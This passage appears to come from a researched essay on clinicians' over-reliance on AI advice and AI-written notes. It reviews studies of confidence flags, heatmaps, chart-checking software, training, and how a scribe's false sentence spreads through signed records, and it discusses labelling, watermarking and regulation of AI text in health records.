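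Red lights would also be less reliable in ordinary use, because wrong advice would be rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, eight out of nine red lights mark a real error. If only 5% are wrong, about three in ten do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI in software security that also summarises research on people, notes that false alarms are a common reason for disuse. Doctors who repeatedly check red lights and find no error may start ignoring them.

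### Explanations and heatmaps

A light can prompt the doctor to be careful but doesn't show what is wrong. An explanation might help more because it shows what the AI based its answer on. Before LLMs reached most hospitals, Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with 457 US clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An AI model gave estimates from the chest X-ray. For three cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians saw explanations of which parts of the image had driven each prediction.

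The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the predictions came with explanations. This small difference could have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have reduced accuracy slightly or improved it by a fair amount. The explanations for biased models plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but clinicians made little use of this information.

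A 2026 study of mammograms had a much better result. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three separate sessions: unaided, with an AI rating of how suspicious each examination looked, and with the rating plus a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the readers followed the altered ratings.

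| When the radiologist saw the altered rating | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving her own | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After giving her own | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps roughly halved the number of readers' mistakes that matched the AI's. The effect appears smaller in the published statistical model, where the odds ratio of 0.56 would lower 36.1% to about 24%.

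Heatmaps may help less in practice than they did in this study. Readers went through the three conditions in sequence, so by the heatmap session they had already seen the same examinations twice, although at least a month separated the sessions. They may have remembered a few, or learned from the second session that the AI's rating was often off by one. The researchers also created the errors by changing the rating after the AI had produced it. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it would sometimes conflict with the changed rating, and a strongly coloured lump beside a mild rating could have alerted doctors to the error. When an AI model makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may match the wrong rating.

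Differences in how easily the AI's answer could be checked may explain why these two experiments appear to conflict. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A radiologist can look at the coloured patch and see whether there is anything there, whereas a hospital doctor who is told that the AI used bone density has to work out that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia. Both studies concern images, so their findings may not apply to written answers, where the explanation is more text from the same model.

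A heatmap also can't help someone who doesn't look at it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an earlier pilot, hid the heatmaps behind a button and recorded how often and for how long each radiologist opened them. Future trials of traffic lights could do the same with the recommendation panel.

### Software that checks the text against the chart

Confidence ratings come from models that assess an answer as a whole. For chart summaries, software can instead compare each statement with the record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that does this in four steps:

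1. An LLM splits the summary into simple claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". It does the same for every note in the patient's chart.
2. For each claim in the summary, a search picks out the chart statements most likely to bear on it, up to 50 in the best version.
3. The LLM reads the claim and those statements, together with the date and author type of each note.
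4. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary stated that a man with a bile duct infection had needed a breathing tube "due to worsening septic shock". VeriFact labelled this as not supported because, according to several nursing notes, staff had put the tube in for a procedure. Unlike a traffic light, VeriFact shows the doctor the conflicting evidence along with the warning. The click-to-inspect method would have had trouble here because it looks for the most similar sentence, and both versions mention the tube.

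To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues had clinicians judge 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 intensive care patients' hospital stays. An LLM wrote some of the summaries, and the patients' doctors wrote the others. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority judgment became its label. On the LLM-written summaries, VeriFact matched this label for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims.

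The paper's abstract sets 92.7% against 88.5%, the highest agreement between clinicians, and suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this. That is too generous. The 88.5% is for single claims, where VeriFact's own figure is 88.8%. The two numbers also measure different things. VeriFact's score compares it with a majority verdict, from which most individual slips have gone, while the clinicians' score compares one fallible person with another. If two people are each right 94% of the time and err independently, they will agree with each other only about 89% of the time:

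> 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

If we ignore the difference between the two negative labels, the clinicians were correct on roughly 94% of single claims and 92% of sentences. By this estimate, VeriFact was about as accurate as one clinician on sentences and somewhat less accurate on claims. That's still impressive for a free model from 2024 that wasn't trained for medicine, and newer models would probably do better.

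High agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are true. In the summary of the man with the breathing tube, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those labels were right, a program that approved every claim would have scored 90% on that summary without flagging any of the other three.

Clinicians often disagreed about the claims that mattered most, those that at least one of the three had labelled as not supported. For such claims in LLM-written summaries, their agreement averaged 34.0%. When one clinician objects and the other two approve, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. So the typical objector seems to have been alone, and the majority overruled her. She may have been wrong, or she may have been the only one to find the conflicting note. If she was right, VeriFact would have been scored as wrong for finding the note too.

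The clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging the statements, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, one doctor would need well over an hour to check a 30-statement summary against the chart. Doctors won't spend that long, which is the best argument for having software check summaries first.

VeriFact can miss errors and raise false alarms. Llama 3.1 both wrote and checked the test summaries, so it might have repeated its own misreadings, as with the GPT rater. Like a source link, VeriFact can't reveal omissions. It also treats the chart as true, so it would approve the rivaroxaban dose based on an old weight. If a doctor adds something she learned at the bedside, VeriFact will find no source for it. On summaries by the patients' own doctors, which contained much of this information, agreement was about 79% even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Hospitals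 could avoid some false alarms by checking the model's draft before the doctor edits it.

Chung and colleagues compared labels but did not have clinicians use the warnings. It is still unknown whether doctors who see the warnings sign notes with fewer errors, or stop reading the lines that VeriFact did not flag.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis should be harder to mislead, and research outside medicine supports this. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Designs like this, which make people think before they accept a suggestion, are usually called cognitive forcing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias.

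Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's analysis of each case before and after they gave their own. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while 43 saw it after answering with conventional resources. Both groups scored higher than physicians who used only conventional resources, who scored 75%.

| Measure | AI's view first | Physician's answer first |
|---|---|---|
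| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the AI nothing further | 11% | 33% |
| AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% of 29 cases | 48% of 29 cases |

The difference in overall score could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), so the supposedly safer order led to worse scores on the decisions that most affect the patient.

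This probably reflects how good the AI was. On its own it scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so anything that brought physicians closer to its answers tended to help. If the AI had been wrong in half the cases, agreeing with it as often might have hurt. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors, so their result is weak evidence about which order protects doctors from bad advice.

The last row of the table shows another problem. The physicians who answered first typed their diagnoses into the same conversation as the case, and the AI's supposedly independent opinion then included all of those diagnoses about half the time. The physicians had avoided anchoring on the AI, but its output now leaned towards their answers. Its agreement was therefore less reassuring than an independent colleague's would be, because it was much less likely to disagree. Software can fix this quite easily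 by running the model on the case alone, storing the result, and showing it after the doctor has answered.

Pesapane's mammogram study did include planted errors, and it made hardly any difference whether radiologists saw the AI's rating before or after giving their own. They accepted the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they had already given their own. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 36.1% may include mistakes radiologists would have made without AI, whereas the 33.9% counts only cases in which they abandoned a correct rating. Still, giving their own rating first evidently didn't stop radiologists from abandoning many correct ones.

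Recording a first answer before seeing the AI's may still be worth the extra minute, because it lets the doctor, and later the hospital, see what the AI changed. Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first read and a written record of it, partly so that departments can teach from cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. The practice suits diagnosis better than chart summaries, because a doctor can't form her own view of a 200-page chart without doing the work that the summary was supposed to save.

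### Required checks and protected time

A hospital could instead require a specific check before a doctor signs. Tests of such rules with clinicians who use LLMs are hard to find. The CORA study came close. It required physicians to rate passages, and they still gave up some correct answers. But because every physician had to do the ratings, the study can't show whether they would have given up more without them.

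The effect of a check on errors probably depends heavily on what the clinician has to do to complete it. A box labelled "I have reviewed this note" takes a second to tick and requires no reading. For the rivaroxaban reply, the software could require the doctor to enter the creatinine clearance and its date from the laboratory result before she accepts the dose. She would have to open the result, and would notice if it was fourteen months old. She wouldn't discover the interacting antiviral unless the software also prompted her to open the medication list. Each extra question takes time, so a hospital could reasonably limit them to items such as doses, allergies and new diagnoses. This is a reasoned guess about design, and no trial has compared the two kinds of check on these replies.

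Any check takes time. Qazi and colleagues list time pressure among the likely causes of automation bias, and the NASA researchers who tried PaperTrail said time pressure led them to rely on AI. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reports that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and concludes that the effect may depend on the task. If so, extra time might help a doctor who has to look something up, but not one who already finds the answer convincing.

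Protected review time also uses up the time that AI saves. A doctor who spends two minutes checking each of 20 scribe notes needs 40 minutes a day. The timing of the review may matter as much as its length. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot often reviewed their drafts hours after the visit. Spending two minutes on each note right after the appointment would plausibly catch more errors than spending 40 minutes on all of them at the end of the day, and a hospital could test this by changing only the schedule.

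### Training

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' two trials had been trained to use LLMs critically, for 20 hours in the earlier trial and at least 10 in the later one. Wrong advice still misled physicians in the earlier trial, so 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect them. The training may have reduced their errors, but neither trial had an untrained group for comparison.

A study of medical students also lacked a comparison group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed. Because every student had the lecture, the study can't show whether the lecture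 reduced the number who did worse.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy fell and those whose accuracy rose both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such cases. That seems sensible, since a lecture can't easily teach what a student learns from finding out that she gave up the right diagnosis because of the chatbot.

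AI can also mislead students who learn with it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students had not yet started clinical work, so they had little knowledge to help them recognise a plausible but wrong explanation. The trial did not test courses, but it suggests that students who practise with a chatbot need someone to correct its mistakes.

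Clinical experience seems to offer some protection. Pesapane's least experienced readers went along with 41.7% of the altered ratings they saw first, and the most experienced with 30.0%, though there were only two readers at each level. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more radiology training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). An effect this large in so few people will probably shrink in a larger study. In both cases the protection came from knowledge of radiology, which a short course on how LLMs work can't provide.

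Other research on AI education relies on what learners report about themselves. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study that followed AI literacy and critical thinking over time, but measured both with questionnaires. Students who feel more critical may not find more errors. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* tested final-year students more directly by having them judge ten GPT-3.5 answers, five of them wrong, but then asked them which earlier teaching had helped. A controlled trial would assign the teaching at random and count the errors each group caught. It should also include correct answers, because students could catch more errors simply by becoming more suspicious of every answer.

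The order of practice cases might matter too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Dratsch's experiment made use of this effect by opening with correct suggestions. A course could instead show doctors a few convincing mistakes in their first hour with a new tool, before a run of good answers makes them less careful. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders.

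NYU Langone may be in a good position to run such a comparison. Its pilot convinced William Small, the lead author, that users need to know how persuasive a wrong summary can be. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note and plans to educate users as the tool spreads. It also plans to turn the tool on for only some clinicians, and to measure the quality of their notes and the time they take. If it also randomly chose which users to train first, and planted a few errors in practice summaries, it could find out whether the training helps them catch mistakes.

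## What happens when AI text becomes part of the chart?

Source links and programs such as VeriFact let clinicians check a model's text against the patient's chart. This works as long as the chart is independent of the model. Once a doctor signs an AI draft, the draft becomes a source document like any other, and the next model to summarise the chart will use it as evidence.

### One wrong sentence, from draft to evidence

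Suppose the man on rivaroxaban sees his GP in March with his wife, who mentions that she had a gastrointestinal bleed in 2023, and the scribe puts the bleed in his history. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) quotes a Reddit post in which a clinician described much the same mistake. After a couple came to an appointment together, the scribe's note attributed the husband's bleed to the wife, alongside her own orthopaedic problem, and the clinician wrote that "it all sounded reasonable".

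| Date | What happens to the sentence | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The scribe drafts "gastrointestinal bleed in 2023", and the GP signs the note that evening | A note signed by the man's own GP |
| 9 June | A colleague carries the history forward into a new note | Two notes by two doctors |
| 20 September | A hospital doctor pastes the history into a discharge letter | A hospital letter that agrees with the GP practice |
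| 4 November | An assistant summarises the chart and mentions the bleed | A summary with links to three genuine documents |

The sentence was a hallucination in March, but by November it no longer fits the definition because three documents support it. The doctor who reads the summary may stop the patient's anticoagulant because of a bleed that never happened, and stopping it would raise the patient's risk of a stroke.

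### Why checks against the chart stop working

A link from the November summary would open the GP's signed note at the exact words. Software that searches for altered quotations would find nothing wrong, and VeriFact would presumably label the claim "supported". If a more accurate model left the bleed out of its summary, a program like OmitEHR could flag it as a possible omission, and a conscientious doctor might put it back.

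The copies also look like corroboration. A reader who finds the bleed in three documents by three doctors has some reason to believe it, unless she knows that all three came from one draft. VeriFact checks each claim against only a limited number of chart statements, so copies of an error could displace the one old letter that records "no history of bleeding".

To find the mistake, someone has to look outside this chain of text. A real bleed would probably have left other traces, such as a fall in haemoglobin or an endoscopy report, but a doctor has to notice that they are missing. The recording of the March visit would settle the question if it still existed, but health authorities often want recordings deleted. Atiku (2026) reports in *Regulating the drafting fiction* that NHS Scotland wants session data deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it, and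 that Manitoba tells clinics to keep it for 30 days. On Manitoba's schedule, the recording would be gone by early April. There is good reason to delete recordings, since Ontario's privacy commissioner warns that they may be virtually impossible to anonymise.

The patient may also catch the error. If he reads the note on the practice's website, he can say that he has never had a bleed. Atiku and Olakotan cite research in which patients found serious errors in their notes, but add that patients often have no practical way to get them corrected. Even if the GP corrects the March note, the June note and the September letter will stay wrong until somebody finds and corrects them too.

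### Evidence from copied notes and interpreters

Doctors were spreading errors by copy and paste long before LLMs. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which at least 90% of inpatient notes were copied or templated. It also cites work linking copying to diagnostic errors that could cause moderate to severe harm. The 90% includes templated notes, so it overstates how often old statements are carried forward. Still, it is common for a statement to be copied into later notes, as happens between March and September in the example.

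Corby and colleagues also interviewed 22 clinicians and trainees at one US academic centre in 2023. The interviewees valued copying and pasting because it saved time, but knew it introduced mistakes. Some felt moral discomfort about it but said the hospital's documentation requirements left them little choice. Several hoped AI would help. It might if it reduces the need to paste, but a model that summarises old notes can also repeat their contents without anyone pasting them.

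Interviews can't show how far an error spreads, but one experiment measured a single step, from an interpreter's spoken mistake to the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and two commercial scribes processed the recordings. One scribe's notes included 11 of the errors and the other's included 12.

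The scribes did worst with errors in the patient's words: one carried over 8 out of 10 and the other all 10. They carried over only 3 and 2 out of 10 errors in the clinician's words, perhaps because they relied on the clinician's original English.

| What the speaker said | What the interpreter said | What the notes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: doesn't hear well, and has ringing in one ear | Only the ringing | One scribe wrote "no other hearing problems" |
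| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Both scribes recorded that the patient had neither |
| Caregiver: the child coughs at night and wheezes | Coughs at night | One scribe included the wheeze, the other left it out |
| Clinician: two tablets every six hours | Every four hours | Both scribes wrote "every six hours" |

Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, so the second note could falsely reassure someone about to prescribe an anticoagulant. The patient never heard the question, but the clinician would probably approve the sentence because she remembers asking about black stools and hearing "no". Her memory is usually the best check on a scribe's draft, but here it would make the error seem correct.

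Her memory could also lead her to delete something true. The scribe that recorded the wheeze had apparently picked it up from the Spanish. A clinician who speaks only English would not have heard about it and might remove it as a hallucination. The last case counted as a success because the notes gave the dose the clinician intended, but the patient would go home with a different instruction and the chart would not show this.

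The study was small and used scripted recordings and the August 2025 versions of the AI scribes. Two of the 11 errors and one of the 12 depended on how the researchers classified unsupported denials. The study didn't compare the scribes with clinicians who wrote their own notes, so it doesn't show that scribes are worse than people. A doctor who didn't speak Spanish would surely have recorded many of the same mistakes. But the results show that a fluent, signed note can hide an error that began before the model wrote anything.

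### When notes train the next model

A model that reads a chart can repeat a false sentence from it. Some researchers also worry about a slower loop, in which developers train new models on notes that older models wrote. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) bases this argument on model collapse, a decline that computer scientists have produced in experiments by repeatedly training models on generated text. A model disproportionately produces common wording and patterns, so unusual cases become rarer in its output. The next model is trained on fewer of these cases and produces them even less often.

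Shih predicts that medical models trained this way would report numbers correctly but misinterpret them. In the paper's thought experiment, a model reads a cancer scan and correctly reports a spot with very high tracer uptake, a value of 12.4, but describes the growing cancer there as normal activity. A doctor who checked the number against the scan would find that it matched.

The argument is theoretical, and Shih says nobody has observed the effect at scale in medicine. It also depends on a fairly closed loop, in which models train mostly on generated text. But hospitals keep adding facts that don't come from a model, such as laboratory results and pathology findings, doctors correct at least some of the drafts, and developers can choose what they train on. The paper's claim that training on generated data "inevitably" causes collapse is therefore too strong for hospital records. The worry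 about rare diseases is reasonable, though, because they have the fewest genuine examples.

Shih proposes that record software mark every AI-assisted entry, and that hospitals keep "Human Vaults" of documents written without generative AI, for training and recalibrating models. Shih acknowledges that filtering out AI text would leave less data. Older records also contain the prejudices of their time, and the vaults would be harder to fill each year now that most US hospitals have AI scribes. Even documents written by people could contain many errors that doctors had pasted from one note to the next.

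### A label and a provenance record

Most proposed remedies include marking the text. The most detailed plan comes from HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data. In its FHIR standard, each item in a chart, such as a diagnosis or a test result, is a separate "resource". HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, still a working draft, describes how software should mark resources that AI has influenced.

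The project began with finer distinctions than it has now. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a post by a project member, separated AI-authored data, which an AI created entirely, from AI-recommended data, which an AI suggested and a person approved, and AI-assisted data, of which a person was the main author. The ballot version had similar codes, including HL7's "Clinician Asserted from AI Reported", but HL7 has since removed its experimental codes. The current draft has a single label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which covers any influence by any kind of AI.

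In a simplified entry for the false bleed, the label would look like this:

```
"resourceType": "Condition",
"id": "gi-bleed-2023",
"meta": {
  "security": [ {
    "code": "AIAST",
    "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
  } ]
},
"code": { "text": "Gastrointestinal bleed, 2023" }
```

The label shows that AI was involved, but not how much it contributed or whether anyone checked the result. Software can also attach the label to one part of a resource, such as the conclusion of a laboratory report whose measurements came from a machine.

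HL7 at first made the AI label optional, saying that labels "may have adverse effects" in some uses. The label is now required for any software that follows the guide. John Moehrke, who helps lead the project, explained in Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) that this is because, without a label, a program would have to search for a provenance record every time it opened anything.

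The provenance record is a separate entry that points to the labelled entry and gives the details. For the bleed, it might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The diagnosis "gastrointestinal bleed, 2023" |
| Recorded | 3 March, 17:40 |
| Reason | AIAST |
| Author | The scribe, with its manufacturer and version |
| Verifier | The GP |
| Inputs | The transcript of the visit and the instructions given to the model |

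With such records, a hospital could recover from a mistake much faster. If it learned that one version of the scribe mixes up speakers, it could find and review everything that version wrote. If it discovered that the March note was wrong, it could look for every AI output that used the note as input. Both searches need provenance records, which HL7 makes optional, so a hospital that adopts only the label could find AI-influenced entries but could not tell which model produced them.

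A complete record can still mislead. The "verifier" field would name the GP, who signed the note without noticing the error, but it wouldn't show what she compared the draft with or for how long. A hospital doctor who sees an AI author and a human verifier could reasonably take the bleed as confirmed. Records can also contain simple mistakes. HL7's own sample entry, for a blood culture, has a recording date almost a year before the AI did its work.

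The label may also get lost when text is copied, because it belongs to the resource or field. When the colleague pastes the history into a new note in June, the label would be missing unless the record software copies it too. The guide also gives no explicit instructions for a chain of several AI systems. Malte Sussdorff, a developer who uses the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors, handles this by saving the speech transcript as a separate item with its own provenance. He was adding an "AI assisted" marker that doctors can click for details, according to Health Samurai. His company's *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026) have separate codes for "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "human-reviewed", which would give a reader more information than HL7's single label.

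### Vendor tags, disclosure lines and watermarks

Hospitals can make AI text in health records traceable without waiting for a standard. *Tracing the Pen* (Nargesi, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to do this. According to the summary in *The charting front just got louder* (2026), one is for the record's vendor to tag the text, much as some systems already flag copied text. Tagging has an advantage over later detection because the software can record which words the model inserted as it inserts them. It could also track which of those words the doctor then changed, and apply the same tag when someone pastes the passage elsewhere.

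A disclosure line is simpler. Under Manitoba's guidance, for instance, it should include words such as "Generated by" and the scribe's name. The line survives printing and faxing, but it applies to the whole note, and a colleague who copies one paragraph will usually leave it out.

A watermark hides the mark in the wording. In one well-known design, software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then nudges the model towards one half, the "green" words. Ordinary writing contains about 50% green words, and watermarked writing contains more. For a text of T words, a detector calculates:

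> z = (number of green words − T ÷ 2) ÷ (½ × √T)

A 200-word note with 130 green words has a z of 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 notes. A 12-word sentence with 9 green words has a z of only 1.7, and about one human sentence in 14 would have at least as many. A watermark might therefore identify a whole generated note but not the one false line about a bleed. Clinical text is also hard to watermark because the model can't choose a different word for "rivaroxaban" or a different number for the dose. Each edit the doctor makes weakens the signal further.

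Shih mentions signed metadata as an alternative to altered wording. The metadata can be precise and hard to forge, but it is lost when someone copies the plain text into another document. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that no marking method can show whether the marked words are true.

### Whether a label changes how clinicians read

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues tested whether labeling advice as AI-generated changes how physicians respond to it. Physicians read chest X-rays alongside written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as AI-generated, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate regardless of the label.

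So the label changed some physicians' opinions of the advice but didn't protect them from its errors. The result also supports the objection to Qazi and colleagues' trial that confident wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source. But the experiment predates today's LLMs and concerned advice on an image. A doctor reading a colleague's note isn't looking for a second opinion and may give the label even less thought.

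Members of the public seem to react more strongly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed people identical answers to medical questions. Those who believed an AI had written the answers, even with a doctor's help, found them less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow the advice. The experiment didn't test whether this belief made them better at spotting mistakes.

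Distrusting every entry labelled as AI-generated would do harm, because a doctor would discount a true penicillin allergy along with a false bleed. In a busy clinic, doctors seem more likely to ignore the label. If an AI scribe drafts 80% of the notes, the label appears on 80% of them and gives a doctor almost no help in choosing which to check. HL7's broad definition makes this worse, because a note that AI only tidied up gets the same label as one it wrote entirely. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026), which is not about medicine, similarly argues that a yes-or-no tag misrepresents work that people and models write together. It recommends explaining how and why someone used AI and what checks followed.

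Missing labels may also mislead doctors, because those who get used to seeing labels on AI text will tend to assume that unlabelled text came from a person. In the example, the March note would have a label and the pasted June version probably wouldn't, so the copy would look more trustworthy than the original.

A label that describes the state of the text, such as "not yet reviewed", would be more useful than one that only names its author, because a doctor would know what has to happen next. Ontario's guidance asks for something similar. Scribe software should flag unreviewed content and prevent its disclosure until a clinician has reviewed it. Clinicians might respond to such a flag by reviewing the text more carefully, or they might just sign it sooner.

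### What the rules require

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. This condition concerns whether the software makes review possible. An assistant that displays the March note beside its advice about the anticoagulant has shown its basis, but the doctor can review it and still be wrong. CORA's physicians also had passages in front of them.

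Federal certification rules adopted in 2024 required developers of certified record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as the tools' intended use and how the developer tested them. This information could help a hospital choose a product, but it can't show a doctor where a particular sentence in a chart came from. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping these requirements.

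In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes it as a set of duties to support the labelling of synthetic content that no person has reviewed. The Act's duty to disclose AI-written text covers text published to inform the public, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. That rule was written for text very different from a signed clinic note. A separate duty requires AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and this could affect hospital software more.

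Atiku analysed 74 official English-language documents from regulators, governments and health services. The 13 that dealt directly with AI scribes treat a clinician's check as the main safeguard. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, for example, wants the clinician to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Other documents warn of invented diagnoses, negative findings recorded as positive, and automation bias.

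The professional standards say much less about how to do the checking. They don't specify whether the doctor should compare the draft with her memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own account. Few documents say how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. Training is expected, but there is no standard for competence. One English testing report found errors in the summaries of every product tested. It also found that accuracy changed over time as suppliers updated their software, so a check that was adequate before an update might not be adequate after it.

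AI text counts as a provisional draft until a clinician signs it, and then as a reliable record, whether or not the conditions for a reliable review existed. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction", a term that doesn't appear in the guidance. Atiku coded the documents alone and removed 344 of the original 714 coding decisions on a second reading, which suggests that the first pass was loose and that the author took the audit seriously. The search also excluded bodies that advise doctors without regulating them, such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, which may offer some of the missing practical advice.

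### The reply that the signer is responsible

Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, argues that a clinician who reviews, edits and approves an AI-drafted document is accountable for it just as if she had typed every word. He was replying to Sun, Miller and Hull, who had argued that AI documentation leaves it unclear who is accountable, and had recommended notifying patients and keeping transcripts for a time. Armitage sees no reason to keep transcripts when software writes the first draft, because nobody keeps them for ordinary consultations.

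A clear rule that whoever signs a note is responsible for its AI-generated text stops a hospital or a doctor from blaming the software, and it gives the signer a reason to read the note. Medicine has long treated dictated letters and notes drafted by trainees the same way.

The argument is weaker as an account of safety. Armitage reasons that bias in a summary could come only from the conversation or notes that the model summarised, and that the clinician's review will deal with other problems. But scribes also add things that nobody said, and doctors sign off on some of these additions. His case against transcripts also overlooks a difference between a scribe's note and one the doctor writes. A doctor can write something false, but she is unlikely to attribute his wife's bleed to the man in a polished sentence that she never thought of.

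Responsibility also depends on conditions the signer may not control. One clinician in Atiku and Olakotan's collection warned colleagues that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Another replied, in effect, that any system which rewards productivity discourages proofreading, and a third clinician left most of the scribe's assessments and plans unchanged. Atiku and Olakotan chose these 484 Reddit comments for what they reveal, not to represent the profession. Still, the comments describe a plausible way for the March note to have gone wrong. The GP knew she was answerable for it, but she had eleven more notes to sign before she could go home.

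The hospital doctor in September and the doctor who reads the summary in November are each responsible for their own decisions, but neither was in the room in March, and the recording no longer exists. If something in the chart gives them a reason to doubt what it says, they can take a few seconds to ask the patient whether he has ever had a bleed.
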